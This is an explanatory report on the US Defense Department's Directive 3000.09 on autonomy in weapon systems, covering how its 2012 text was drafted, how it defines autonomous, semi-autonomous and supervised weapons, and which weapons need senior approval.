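# The Pentagon's 2012 Directive on Autonomy in Weapons: How It Was Made and How It Shaped AI Governance

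## What the directive is and the terms it uses

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The Department issued it on 21 November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version on 25 January 2023. It covers the design, testing and use of such weapons, and it names the officials who must approve the more novel ones. Its central rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

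Few governments had written anything comparable in the directive's early years. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre and Horowitz called the United States "a notable exception" among states for having any guidelines.

### An order inside the Department

A directive is an internal order that the Department of Defense uses for policy set by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense. Ashton Carter signed the 2012 text as Deputy Secretary, and Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 text in the same post. Congress passed neither text, and neither is a law. In 2012 the department's website described directives and its other issuances as documents that codify its own policies and its procedures for carrying out federal law, executive orders and presidential directives, so the directive ranks below all three.

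The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) applies to the Secretary's office, the military departments, the combatant commands and "all other organizational entities within the DoD". It does not apply to manufacturers, foreign armies or civilian agencies. It still affects companies that want to sell autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, because the heads of the services may consider for support only weapons that conform to it.

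The directive is the Department's own policy, so the Department can rewrite it. Under the 2012 text, officials had to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would lapse on 21 November 2022. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary may waive the extra review by senior officials that certain weapons otherwise require. The 2012 text allowed such a waiver for everything on the reviewers' list except the legal review, which checks the weapon against the law of war.

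A president can also order a change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days to issue an updated directive and told the Department to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, describes this as the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. That is fair if the five-year deadline set in 2012 counts only as an expiry date.

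Congress has imposed reporting requirements related to the directive but leaves its contents to the Pentagon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The act for 2025 adds an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 requires notice of any waiver. These provisions do not give lawmakers a vote on changes or waivers.

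Under a September 2025 executive order, the Department of Defense also uses the title Department of War, so recent documents refer to the Secretary of War.

### Weapons with autonomous functions before 2012

The first homing munitions, projectiles that correct their own course towards a target, date from the Second World War. The German navy's Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres after launch, then switched on two underwater microphones to detect the noise of a ship's propeller and steer towards it. The American counterpart, the air-dropped "Fido", went into combat against German submarines in May 1943. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) begins its history with Fido.

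In Scharre and Horowitz's view, homing did not much change the job of the person firing. A submarine crew still found a ship, aimed the Wren at it and fired, and the homing device made up for errors of aim. Firing into empty ocean in the hope of meeting a ship would have wasted a torpedo. Many modern missiles work on the same principle, but a fighter pilot may launch one at an aircraft too distant to see, using radar data alone. The missile may then fly to a point in the sky before it switches on its seeker and homes in on whatever matches its target profile. The pilot has to time and direct the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view at that moment. The pilot still chooses the target, but that choice depends on procedure as much as on hardware.

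The CBU-105, which American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, extends the principle further. The attacker chooses a group of armoured vehicles, and the bomb glides to it and releases 40 small munitions. Each munition then uses laser and infrared sensors to find a vehicle within the group.

Air and missile defence led to greater autonomy because incoming missiles leave too little time for a person to approve every shot. In the 1980s the US Army introduced Patriot, a land-based system against aircraft and missiles, and the Navy introduced Aegis, which does the same job for ships. Both have an automatic mode for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. Once operators switch it on, the system picks out incoming threats that fit preset criteria and fires at them, while the operators watch and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before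 they reach a ship, works similarly.

By Scharre and Horowitz's count, at least 30 countries had such defences in service or in development by 2015. They had used them only to protect bases and vehicles with people in them from missiles, rockets and aircraft, and never against people. The operators sat close enough to shut the machine down by hand, but an engagement may end before they can stop a mistake, leaving them able only to prevent another.

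A few older weapons had no human supervisor. CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a mine that lay anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it heard a hostile one. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s, which was never used in combat, flew to where a ship was expected to be and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached in the meantime. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers, could search 62 square miles on its own. It passed its tests, but before the directive was issued, the Department's leaders declined to field it because they feared that it would hit the wrong thing, especially in wider or longer searches.

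### Why armed drones made the question pressing

The armed drones in the news around 2012 had little autonomy. As Scharre and Horowitz point out, people piloted them remotely and controlled every use of their weapons, and the drones drew publicity because of how they were used. But remote control depends on a communications link, which an enemy can jam. Designers therefore have to decide whether an aircraft that loses its link should break off, finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen, or look for targets by itself.

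A drone also lacks the last safeguard of the older defences, since nobody is on board to pull the plug.

According to CNAS, weapon designers were asking the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2009 how much autonomy it would allow. The Department answered with the 2012 directive, which it drafted internally. Under the directive, if communications fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

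The problem has since become routine. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on the legal and policy site Just Security, describes Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact by itself.

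### Three classes of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who picks the target, and pays no attention to how clever the machine is.

In the 2012 text, the Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person switches it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. The glossary defines selecting a target as determining that a particular target or group of targets is to be attacked, so a radar that only finds and ranks candidates does not select targets. A household thermostat is autonomous in this way, since the owner sets a rule and the device then turns on the heating without further input. The 2023 text drops the word "human" from the definition, but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text also defines an operator as a person.

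The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The system may do nearly everything else, including tracking possible targets, alerting the operator to them, timing the shot and steering the missile to its target. Homing missiles belong in this class.

A supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that selects and attacks targets without operators approving each one, though they can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The 2012 text calls it "human-supervised", and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls it "operator-supervised". Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode are the standard examples.

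Two weapons that destroy radars show where the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous falls. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so the person firing it must already know which radar to hit. The Israeli Harpy can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours until a radar that fits its criteria switches on, then dive at it. The Harpy's sensor need not be more sophisticated than the HARM's. Scharre and Horowitz class the Harpy as autonomous because the person who launches it knows only what kind of target it will destroy.

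Some critics reject that distinction, arguing that a homing missile's seeker selects targets. Scharre and Horowitz replied that, on this reading, autonomous weapons had existed for about seventy years and the debate concerned nothing new. They also thought the wording could be tighter, and proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one intended to attack targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged". The dispute matters in practice because any rule or ban that borrows the definition also adopts its boundary on which weapons count as autonomous.

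Another weakness in the wording is that the same machine can meet both definitions. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its capability, as one that "can" select targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use, as one "intended" to attack only what a person has selected. One example, from Just Security, is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, so in practice it runs as a semi-autonomous weapon.

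It is also unclear how cohesive a "specific target group" must be. The current policy's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spots it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones find and attack the tanks one by one, it is hard to say whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose.

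Some things lie outside the directive altogether, among them cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and mines.

### Human in, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion uses terms that do not appear in the directive and that describe a person's place in a machine's cycle of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person before it continues. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts by itself and nobody can intervene.

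The Congressional Research Service matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop", supervised weapons to "on the loop" and autonomous weapons to "out of the loop". This works as a rough guide but is inaccurate in places. A pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile may be unable to call it back, and in ordinary speech is then out of the loop. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous, and so "in the loop", because the pilot chose the target aircraft before firing. The directive's autonomous class also includes supervised weapons, which are a separate category under the loop terms.

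The loop terms are also misleading because the directive does not require a person to stay in or on the loop throughout an attack. CNAS warns against reading such a requirement into it. The directive gives senior officials a process for approving or rejecting new uses of autonomy, including fully autonomous weapons.

### Timeline

- 21 November 2012: Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signs the 2012 text, which takes effect the same day.
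- 8 May 2017: The Department of Defense issues Change 1 to the 2012 text.
- 21 February 2020: The Secretary of Defense adopts five ethical principles for the Department's use of AI.
- 25 January 2023: The 2023 text, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved, takes effect and cancels the 2012 text.
- 5 June 2026: President Donald Trump signs NSPM-11, which orders an update of the directive within 90 days.

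## How the 2012 directive was drafted

Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the 2012 directive, but a staff working group wrote it over about 18 months. Paul Scharre, then a civilian policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led the group. Much of the public account comes from Scharre, who has discussed the directive in interviews ever since, and from David Ochmanek, a deputy assistant secretary who spoke to the trade press around the time of its release. Carter added a few remarks years later. The three men explain fairly well why the Pentagon wanted a policy, but they reveal much less about what the group debated.

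### Why the Pentagon wanted a policy

Scharre enlisted in 2001 and served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger. On a patrol in Iraq in 2007, his unit came across a roadside bomb. He expected a technician in a heavy protective suit to deal with it, but a small robot rolled up instead. Scharre told this story to TIME and in *Killer Robots and the Future of War* (2020), an episode of the podcast *Brave New Planet*. When he moved to the Pentagon, one of the first things he looked into was how robots could keep soldiers further from danger.

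In a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Scharre described an "awakening" inside the Department around 2009. American forces had sent thousands of robots to Iraq and Afghanistan for bomb disposal and overhead surveillance, and he doubted that anyone had planned to do so before the wars. Officials then began to draw up roadmaps for robots to also work underwater, haul supplies and evacuate the wounded. The roadmaps assumed more autonomy, though what that meant was "very fuzzy". Some of the machines carried weapons, and people at the Pentagon started asking how much autonomy they could accept in those.

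Scharre is the only source for this description of the mood. CNAS also dates the weapon designers' questions to 2009, but Scharre now works there, so its history may not be independent of his. The designers had a practical reason to ask, because without a written policy they could easily spend years on a weapon that the leadership would then decline to field, as had happened with LOCAAS.

Some of the Pentagon's advisers wanted it to adopt autonomy faster. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published "The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems", which urged the Department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The Federation of American Scientists quoted that line alongside the new directive a few months later. It is doubtful that the report affected the drafting, since the directive's eight references are all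 the Pentagon's own issuances and do not include it. The two documents also conflict less than they seem to, because a developer who wants to use autonomy aggressively first needs to know what the leadership will approve.

In *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), a news item in the journal Industrial Robot, Ochmanek said the rules were not meant to discourage anyone from developing an autonomous weapon, but anyone seeking approval for one would have to show rigorous testing. He also said that no programme then under way would produce such a weapon: "This directive is, for once, out ahead of events." That seems slightly at odds with designers already asking about limits in 2009, though they could have asked long before they were close to reaching them.

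### The working group

According to Ochmanek, the directive had been in development for 18 months, with help from the Joint Staff (the military officers who support the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs), the acquisitions office, the General Counsel's office, the military services and the research and development community. Counting back from the signing, work would have begun in about May 2011. Carter was then running the acquisitions office and became Deputy Secretary that October, so he may have known of the draft before it reached him for signature.

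The 2012 directive gives responsibilities to nearly every office on Ochmanek's list. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition approve the more novel weapons. The General Counsel guides the legal reviews. The services must write the training and tactics, do the testing, and submit weapons for approval. The under secretary for acquisition also sets research priorities, including better ways to test autonomous systems. The Office of the Under Secretary for Policy, where Scharre worked, is responsible for the directive, and the under secretary must reconsider the guidance as technology changes.

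Ochmanek named no civilian agency or outside organisation among the contributors, and he mentioned no disagreements. There may have been some, since the services and the acquisitions office want weapons that work in a fast war and the lawyers have to defend what those weapons do, but this is a guess. The finished directive is better evidence of what the group settled on than of who had wanted something else.

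### Drawing the line at selecting targets

The group had to define an autonomous weapon before it could write rules for one. According to Dan Saxon's chapter *A human touch* (2016), the drafters chose selecting and engaging targets as the test because they wanted to focus on the lethal function, the point at which human judgment and the law of armed conflict apply. A machine's ability to navigate or find a parking space would not affect whether it met the definition.

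Scharre defended the same choice in Metis' *What degree of human involvement should there be in the use of force?* (2021), an interview from the Bundeswehr University Munich. He said that engineers define autonomy in many different ways. He considers it largely fruitless to separate simple "automatic" machines from clever "autonomous" ones, because people tend to call a machine autonomous only while it seems mysterious, and decide that it is just following its program once they can look inside. Asking which functions the machine performs avoids this problem. It also allows for a weapon whose sensor and launcher are in different places, since the question is then whether the whole system finds and attacks targets by itself.

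Saxon writes that the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is becoming "a distinction without a difference". His example is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the United States classes as semi-autonomous although it can fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. Scharre thinks the missile has more autonomous features but is not an autonomous weapon. He concedes that the distinction seems clear in principle but gets blurry in real weapons.

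The categories also match the weapons the Department had at the time fairly closely. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment may go ahead without the three officials' approval. In C4ISRNET's 2019 article *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*, Robert Work, who became Deputy Secretary in 2014, said that the Department had exactly one such weapon in 2012, a jamming missile called the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, and that the drafters simply described it. The exemption for supervised defences can be read the same way, since it fits Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx.

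Work overstates his case when he says that the directive pertained only to weapons that existed in 2012. The text sets out a procedure for weapons outside the familiar categories, and Ochmanek spent most of his interview on it. Still, Work's account explains the directive's division of weapons, which otherwise looks like a moral ranking. The group seems to have exempted weapons the military already had and understood, and to have sent everything else to senior officials.

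### Why the group did not require approval of each shot

The drafters called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than requiring a person to approve every attack. The phrase doesn't specify who must do what. Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author on the CNAS paper and later the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that the directive deliberately omits "human in the loop." He was describing the current text, and he is not among the people publicly named as drafters of the 2012 version. But that version also omits the phrase, and the weapons of the time were a good reason to leave it out.

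A rule requiring human approval for each shot would have banned the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, which ships and bases already relied on. Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch raise a subtler problem, because the pilot and whoever wrote the firing procedure share the judgment, and both exercise it before the shot. The directive classifies these missiles as semi-autonomous because of those procedures.

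Scharre's description of a cruise missile strike shows how hard it would be to identify one person who decides. Targeting staff plan the targets, and others approve them and put them on a list. Someone decides to launch the strike, people on the ship plan it, a commander authorises the launch, and another person may press the button. All of them carry some responsibility, and a rule about only the last person would miss most of the judgment involved. Scharre was speaking in 2021 about modern militaries in general, not recounting the group's discussions, so his description can only suggest how he, as the group's leader, thought about the matter.

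The drafters also did not expect the text to govern the cases that most alarm the public. An unnamed defence official who had worked on the drafting told the trade press that outsiders "tend to leap to the hardest case". The official gave the example of telling apart two cars on a road, one carrying an ally and one an enemy, and said that this would take an enormous amount of data, that machines would have no advantage at it, and that the Department did not want to build a robot for it. If that was the general view, the drafters would have thought a flexible phrase safe enough, since the approval procedure could catch more unusual cases.

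Scharre told C4ISRNET in 2019 that the directive lays out a process for thinking about such weapons and reviewing them, but does not settle the Department's larger policy on autonomy and human control. He regards labels such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as bumper stickers, and would rather ask what people should still do in lethal decisions if robots could do anything we wanted.

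In an interview with GZERO Media (2019), Carter said that under the directive a human being would always be involved in the decision to use lethal force. The text is less strict, since it allows officials to approve fully autonomous weapons.

Carter's reasons were about responsibility, which he explained more vividly in the Brave New Planet episode. He imagined telling the press, the morning after a strike had accidentally killed women and children, that "the machine did it". He said he would be crucified for that, and should be. The closest the directive comes to this view is a sentence that makes everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons answerable for doing so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Carter could sign a directive that lets a machine choose a target without abandoning his principle, as long as a person had to answer for activating the machine.

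### Why testing fills so much of the text

The 2012 directive reads more like an engineering standard than an essay on killer robots. Its stated purposes are to assign responsibilities and to reduce "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or things the operators did not intend to hit. One of its four annexes deals only with testing. Another lists what the three officials must confirm before a weapon enters formal development. Three of the five items on that list cover finishing attacks within the time the commander intended, safeguards against failure or hijacking, and plans for testing. The other two concern human judgment and the law.

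The group had reason to worry, because Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning from a raid as an incoming anti-radar missile. The aircraft's friend-or-foe signal did not register. The battery's crew had very little time and believed they were under attack, so they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The operators brought their launchers to readiness, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired without a further order, killing the pilot.

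These accidents are relevant to the directive's wording as well as to testing. A rule that a person must approve each shot might have saved the Navy pilot, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the people who fired on it did approve the shot, relying on a wrong label on a screen.

Whether the drafters had the shootdowns in mind is harder to establish. The 2012 text mentions neither, and Ochmanek does not mention them in his remarks in Industrial Robot. Scharre cites them as accidents with automated air defences in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, but that interview came long after the drafting. The directive would certainly cover a repeat of them. It lists human error and breakdowns between operator and machine, alongside software faults, as possible causes of failure, and it requires displays that trained operators can readily understand.

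Another provision has a clearer link to malfunctions. The 2012 text exempted supervised weapons from the extra approval only when they defended bases and vehicles with people in them. Scharre (2023) explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the revised directive, that this limit kept people physically beside the weapon, where they could, for example, shut it down by hand if it went wrong.

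The directive's testing rules are unusually concrete. Any change to a weapon after it has passed its first operational tests requires more testing. Testers must run a regression test to check that new software has not broken something that used to work. They must also look for new operating states and for changes in what the directive calls the state transition matrix, a table showing which states the system can move to from each state. For example, a software patch that let an air-defence system go straight from standby to automatic fire would add an entry to this table. Each new or altered state then needs its own tests, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order the whole process repeated.

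*DOD Directive on "Autonomy in Weapons Systems"* (2012), posted on the law blog Opinio Juris within a week of the signature, explains why the directive relies on repeated review from the design stage onwards. A change to another system can have unintended effects on a weapon, so a single inspection before purchase is not enough.

Critics thought the group was asking for something testers could not deliver. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* pointed to the requirement that weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Testers would struggle to recreate a battlefield, and an enemy who changes tactics in response to the weapon is hard to predict. Most of the causes of failure the directive lists, such as jamming, decoys and battlefield surprises, are outside a developer's control, and the roboticist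 Noel Sharkey, whom the review cites, took the list as proof of "the weakness of the whole enterprise".

The drafters could have answered that the list is meant to make developers plan for jamming and decoys, and that a weapon that fails the tests should not get approval. That answer depends on officials being willing to refuse approval.

### The signature and "Losing Humanity"

Carter signed the directive on 21 November 2012. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic had published "Losing Humanity", a report calling for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Commentators noticed the coincidence immediately.

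In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that also wanted a ban, Mark Gubrud said the Department "quietly released" the directive as news of the report was spreading. The report's main argument was that robots cannot tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military gain, as the law of war requires. The directive exempted only weapons that target equipment, and it left legal responsibility with commanders and operators. Gubrud wrote that this approach "seems calculated to preempt" the report's argument. The ethicist Wallach was more careful about cause in *Terminating the Terminator* (2013). He allowed that the two documents might have nothing in common except their timing, but he argued that the directive should still be read as an attempt to calm the public and to block restrictions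 on robotic weapons.

Neither writer offers evidence from inside the Pentagon, and the evidence that does come from inside suggests there was no connection. Ochmanek denied one, citing the 18 months of work on the directive. He had an obvious interest in the denial, but the text supports his account. It includes a procedure for regression tests and assigns duties to ten sets of officials, which is too much to have been written in two days during a holiday week. Human Rights Watch notes the two-day gap between its report and the directive but claims no credit.

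"Losing Humanity" also classifies weapons by whether humans are in, on or out of the loop, terms the directive never uses. Both documents treat missile defences such as Phalanx leniently, but for different reasons. Human Rights Watch calls these systems automatic, which puts them outside its proposed ban, while the directive counts them as autonomous but exempts them from the extra approval. If the drafting group had revised the directive to answer the report, the text would probably show more signs of it.

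The wording of the draft may have stayed open until quite late, though. The 2012 text cites the 26 September 2012 version of the Department's rules on issuing directives, so somebody was still updating at least the references within eight weeks of the signature. Human Rights Watch was presumably finishing its report by then. If anyone at the Pentagon knew the report was coming, they could have hurried the final approvals, even after 18 months of drafting, but no public evidence shows that they did.

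Carter's own memory is not reliable enough to settle the matter. He told GZERO Media that he wrote the directive at a time when "nobody was talking about it", but the Defense Science Board had published its report that summer, and weapon designers had been asking for guidance since 2009. His claim to have written it is also hard to reconcile with Ochmanek's account of contributors from across the Department, unless Carter meant that he had asked for the directive or had taken a close interest in the draft.

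The report did affect how the Department talked about the directive after its release. The news item *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones*, which gives the release date as 27 November, shows officials already replying to critics. The unnamed drafter who complained about people leaping to the hardest case was responding to "reports" from outside the Pentagon. The same official promised meetings to brief interested parties on the policy.

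## How the directive decides which weapons need senior approval

Under the 2012 directive, a programme office with a new weapon first checks whether the directive applies to it, and then whether its planned use falls into one of three exempt classes. If the directive applies and the use is not exempt, two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Department changed some details in 2023 but kept the basic procedure.

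### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic (by physical impact or blast) or not. The 2012 text excludes cyber systems, unarmed vehicles without a crew, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, mines, and unexploded ordnance.

Most of these exclusions are easy to understand. An unguided shell cannot choose a target, and a laser-guided bomb flies to the spot where someone points the laser. Mines do explode without anyone deciding at that moment, but Scharre argued in a 2014 article for Just Security that they are a different problem, because they are simple enough to be predictable and the person who lays one knows where it is. He made an exception for mines that release a torpedo, such as CAPTOR, since these in effect select and attack targets by themselves. The directive makes no such exception and does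 not define a mine, so a new version of CAPTOR could arguably go ahead without senior approval. The United States had retired its torpedo mines by the time Scharre wrote, so the question may never have come up.

The directive applies only to the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2013 that it does not bind the CIA, which was running its own drone strikes. The organisation also objected to the export rule, which subjects foreign sales to the Pentagon's existing checks on technology transfer. If the three officials ever approved a lethal autonomous weapon, the United States might be able to sell it abroad and would then lose exclusive control over its use.

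### The three exempt classes

The exemption covers only the senior approval. Exempt weapons are still subject to the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules and to the directive's general requirements on testing, training, operator displays and legal review.

The broadest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected. They may use lethal force against any kind of target, including people. The main condition is that a weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start choosing its own targets if it loses communications. A weapon that did so would no longer be semi-autonomous anyway, so almost nothing in this class needs senior approval.

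Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval only if they meet a much narrower set of conditions. A person must be able to step in and stop the weapon, and it must not select humans as targets. It must be used for "local defense" against an attack that is too fast or too large for people to handle shot by shot. It must also protect either an installation with people in it or the crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries it.

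Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt, and they need no supervisor. Scharre's example is a version of the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy that flies through enemy territory, sending out false signals and jamming radars.

The idea of treating equipment differently from people existed well before the directive. According to *US killer robot policy*, Mark Gubrud's 2013 article for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected to autonomous weapons at a 2003 meeting because they assumed that robots could not tell civilians from combatants or judge how much civilian harm an attack would cause. John Canning, a Navy scientist, suggested a way around the objection: robots could attack equipment, including other robots, on their own, but would normally need a person's permission to attack people. It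 is unknown whether the drafters had Canning's proposal in mind, but their exemptions follow similar reasoning.

The distinction protects civilians less than it seems to, because it depends on what the weapon targets and not on who dies. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, made this point in *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), a Duck of Minerva blog post written within days of the directive's release. She noted that an attack on a generator is an attack on equipment, but it may kill dialysis patients.

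All three exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, so the same hardware can be exempt in one role and need approval in another. The directive therefore requires combatant commanders, who run operations in the field, to make sure the three officials have approved any use or modification of a weapon that falls outside the exemptions.

### What the three officials must confirm

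The reviewers in the 2012 text are the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. All three must approve a weapon, so any one of them can stop it.

The three officials make their first decision before "formal development", a term the directive's glossary does not define. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, it corresponds to what the Pentagon calls Milestone B, when a programme leaves the research stage. Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments come before that point, and Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, confirmed to reporters that the directive does not cover them. A team can therefore build and try out an autonomous weapon before any of the officials has to review it.

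The officials work from a checklist at each stage. The second checklist is longer and requires them to confirm results, while the first requires only designs and plans.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment | The weapon, its procedures and its training have demonstrated this, and people can use it lawfully and with care |
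| Timing | The design completes an attack in the time the commander intended, or else stops or seeks more input from an operator | No separate check |
| Safeguards | The design reduces the likelihood or effects of failures that could cause unintended attacks or loss of control | Sufficient safeguards are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions |
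| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand the weapon's limits |
| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can understand the displays, follow the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Gubrud thought these requirements were not much stricter than those for any other weapon, and he was largely right. Every weapon needs testing and trained operators, and the legal review is standard too. Department of Defense lawyers told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the Department reviews the weapons it intends to buy for consistency with domestic law and the country's international obligations, including arms control agreements. The procedure mostly adds named senior people who must confirm that all this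 has happened and would be accountable if it had not.

Carpenter considered the legal review the strongest and least ambiguous part of the directive. A weapon that nobody can direct at a lawful target is illegal even if senior officials approve it, and she thought some autonomous weapons might fail the review for that reason. The directive requires the review even though no treaty obliges the United States to conduct one under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the country never joined.

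### The urgent-need waiver

In cases of "urgent military operational need", the three officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive their requirements. Read literally, this covers both the approvals and the checklists. Only the legal review cannot be waived. The text does not define urgent need, set an end date for a waiver or require anyone to report one.

Human Rights Watch called this a loophole within a loophole and warned that the Pentagon could develop and field lethal autonomous weapons without some of the testing and design safeguards. The warning slightly overstates the waiver's effect. The waiver lifts the requirements in the section on senior review, but the general rules on testing and design are elsewhere in the directive and apply to every weapon it covers. A programme with a waiver would still have to test its weapon, but no senior official would have to confirm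 that the tests were good enough. In a hurried wartime programme, that confirmation may be the most important safeguard.

Human Rights Watch considered the approval procedure itself a loophole. It read the directive as banning lethal force by fully autonomous weapons for up to ten years unless senior officials waived the ban, and called the policy "in effect a moratorium". Gubrud asked a Defense Department spokesman about this, who replied that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything" and that the ten-year expiry date was routine. An article on the legal site Lawfare also says that Human Rights Watch mischaracterised the directive.

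The text supports the spokesman. It requires officials to approve certain weapons but contains no ban for them to waive. Human Rights Watch had a point about the practical effect, since a lethal autonomous weapon not covered by the exemption for supervised defences cannot go ahead without that approval. Gubrud, replying to Carpenter under her post, thought the arrangement suited the Pentagon well because it could deny having approved any killer robots while keeping the option to do so.

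### Five weapons under the 2012 rules

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, such as Phalanx, needs no senior approval. In automatic mode it picks its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon. It is exempt because a person supervises it, its targets are missiles, and it is mounted on the ship it defends, which meets the directive's condition of "onboard defense of manned platforms". The exemption would probably also cover firing at a crewed aircraft, because Scharre counted aircraft and vehicles as objects when he explained the rule against selecting people in the 2023 commentary.

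A fire-and-forget missile that a pilot sends at a chosen tank formation also needs no senior approval. Under the rules, it doesn't matter that there are people in the tanks or that nobody can call the missile back. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because the directive's definition includes homing munitions whose operators follow procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. The pilot doesn't have to choose which missile hits which tank.

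This result depends on the pilot choosing a formation of vehicles to attack. The CBU-105 scatters small munitions over a group of vehicles. Scharre noted that if a pilot dropped it blindly into an area with no known vehicles, the weapon would be selecting its own targets. Under the 2012 rules, a commander who planned to use it that way would first need the three officials' approval, even though the bomb itself was unchanged.

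A loitering munition that finds and attacks radars by itself, such as Israel's Harpy, would need senior approval if the Pentagon developed one. It counts as autonomous because the person launching it does not know which radar it will hit. The directive exempts some unsupervised weapons that target equipment, but only if they use "non-lethal, non-kinetic force", and the Harpy destroys a radar by diving into it. Adding a human supervisor would not exempt it either, because the exemption for supervised weapons covers only local defence, and the Harpy searches a wide area.

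A weapon that jammed the same radars without destroying them would be exempt from senior approval, as the American decoy is. So would one that sent its findings to an operator who then chose which radar to attack. Israel's Harop, a later version of the Harpy, keeps a person involved in selecting the target in this way.

A supervised gun that selects people as targets needs senior approval even if it guards a base with soldiers inside, because the exemption for supervised defences applies "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Such a gun may already exist. According to Scharre and Horowitz, some sources report that a South Korean sentry robot can fire at people by itself under supervision, while others say that a person must authorise each shot. If a person chooses each target, the gun is semi-autonomous and exempt, so whether an American gun of this type needed approval would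 depend on which account was correct. Making the gun non-lethal would not exempt it, because the exemption for non-lethal weapons covers only attacks on equipment.

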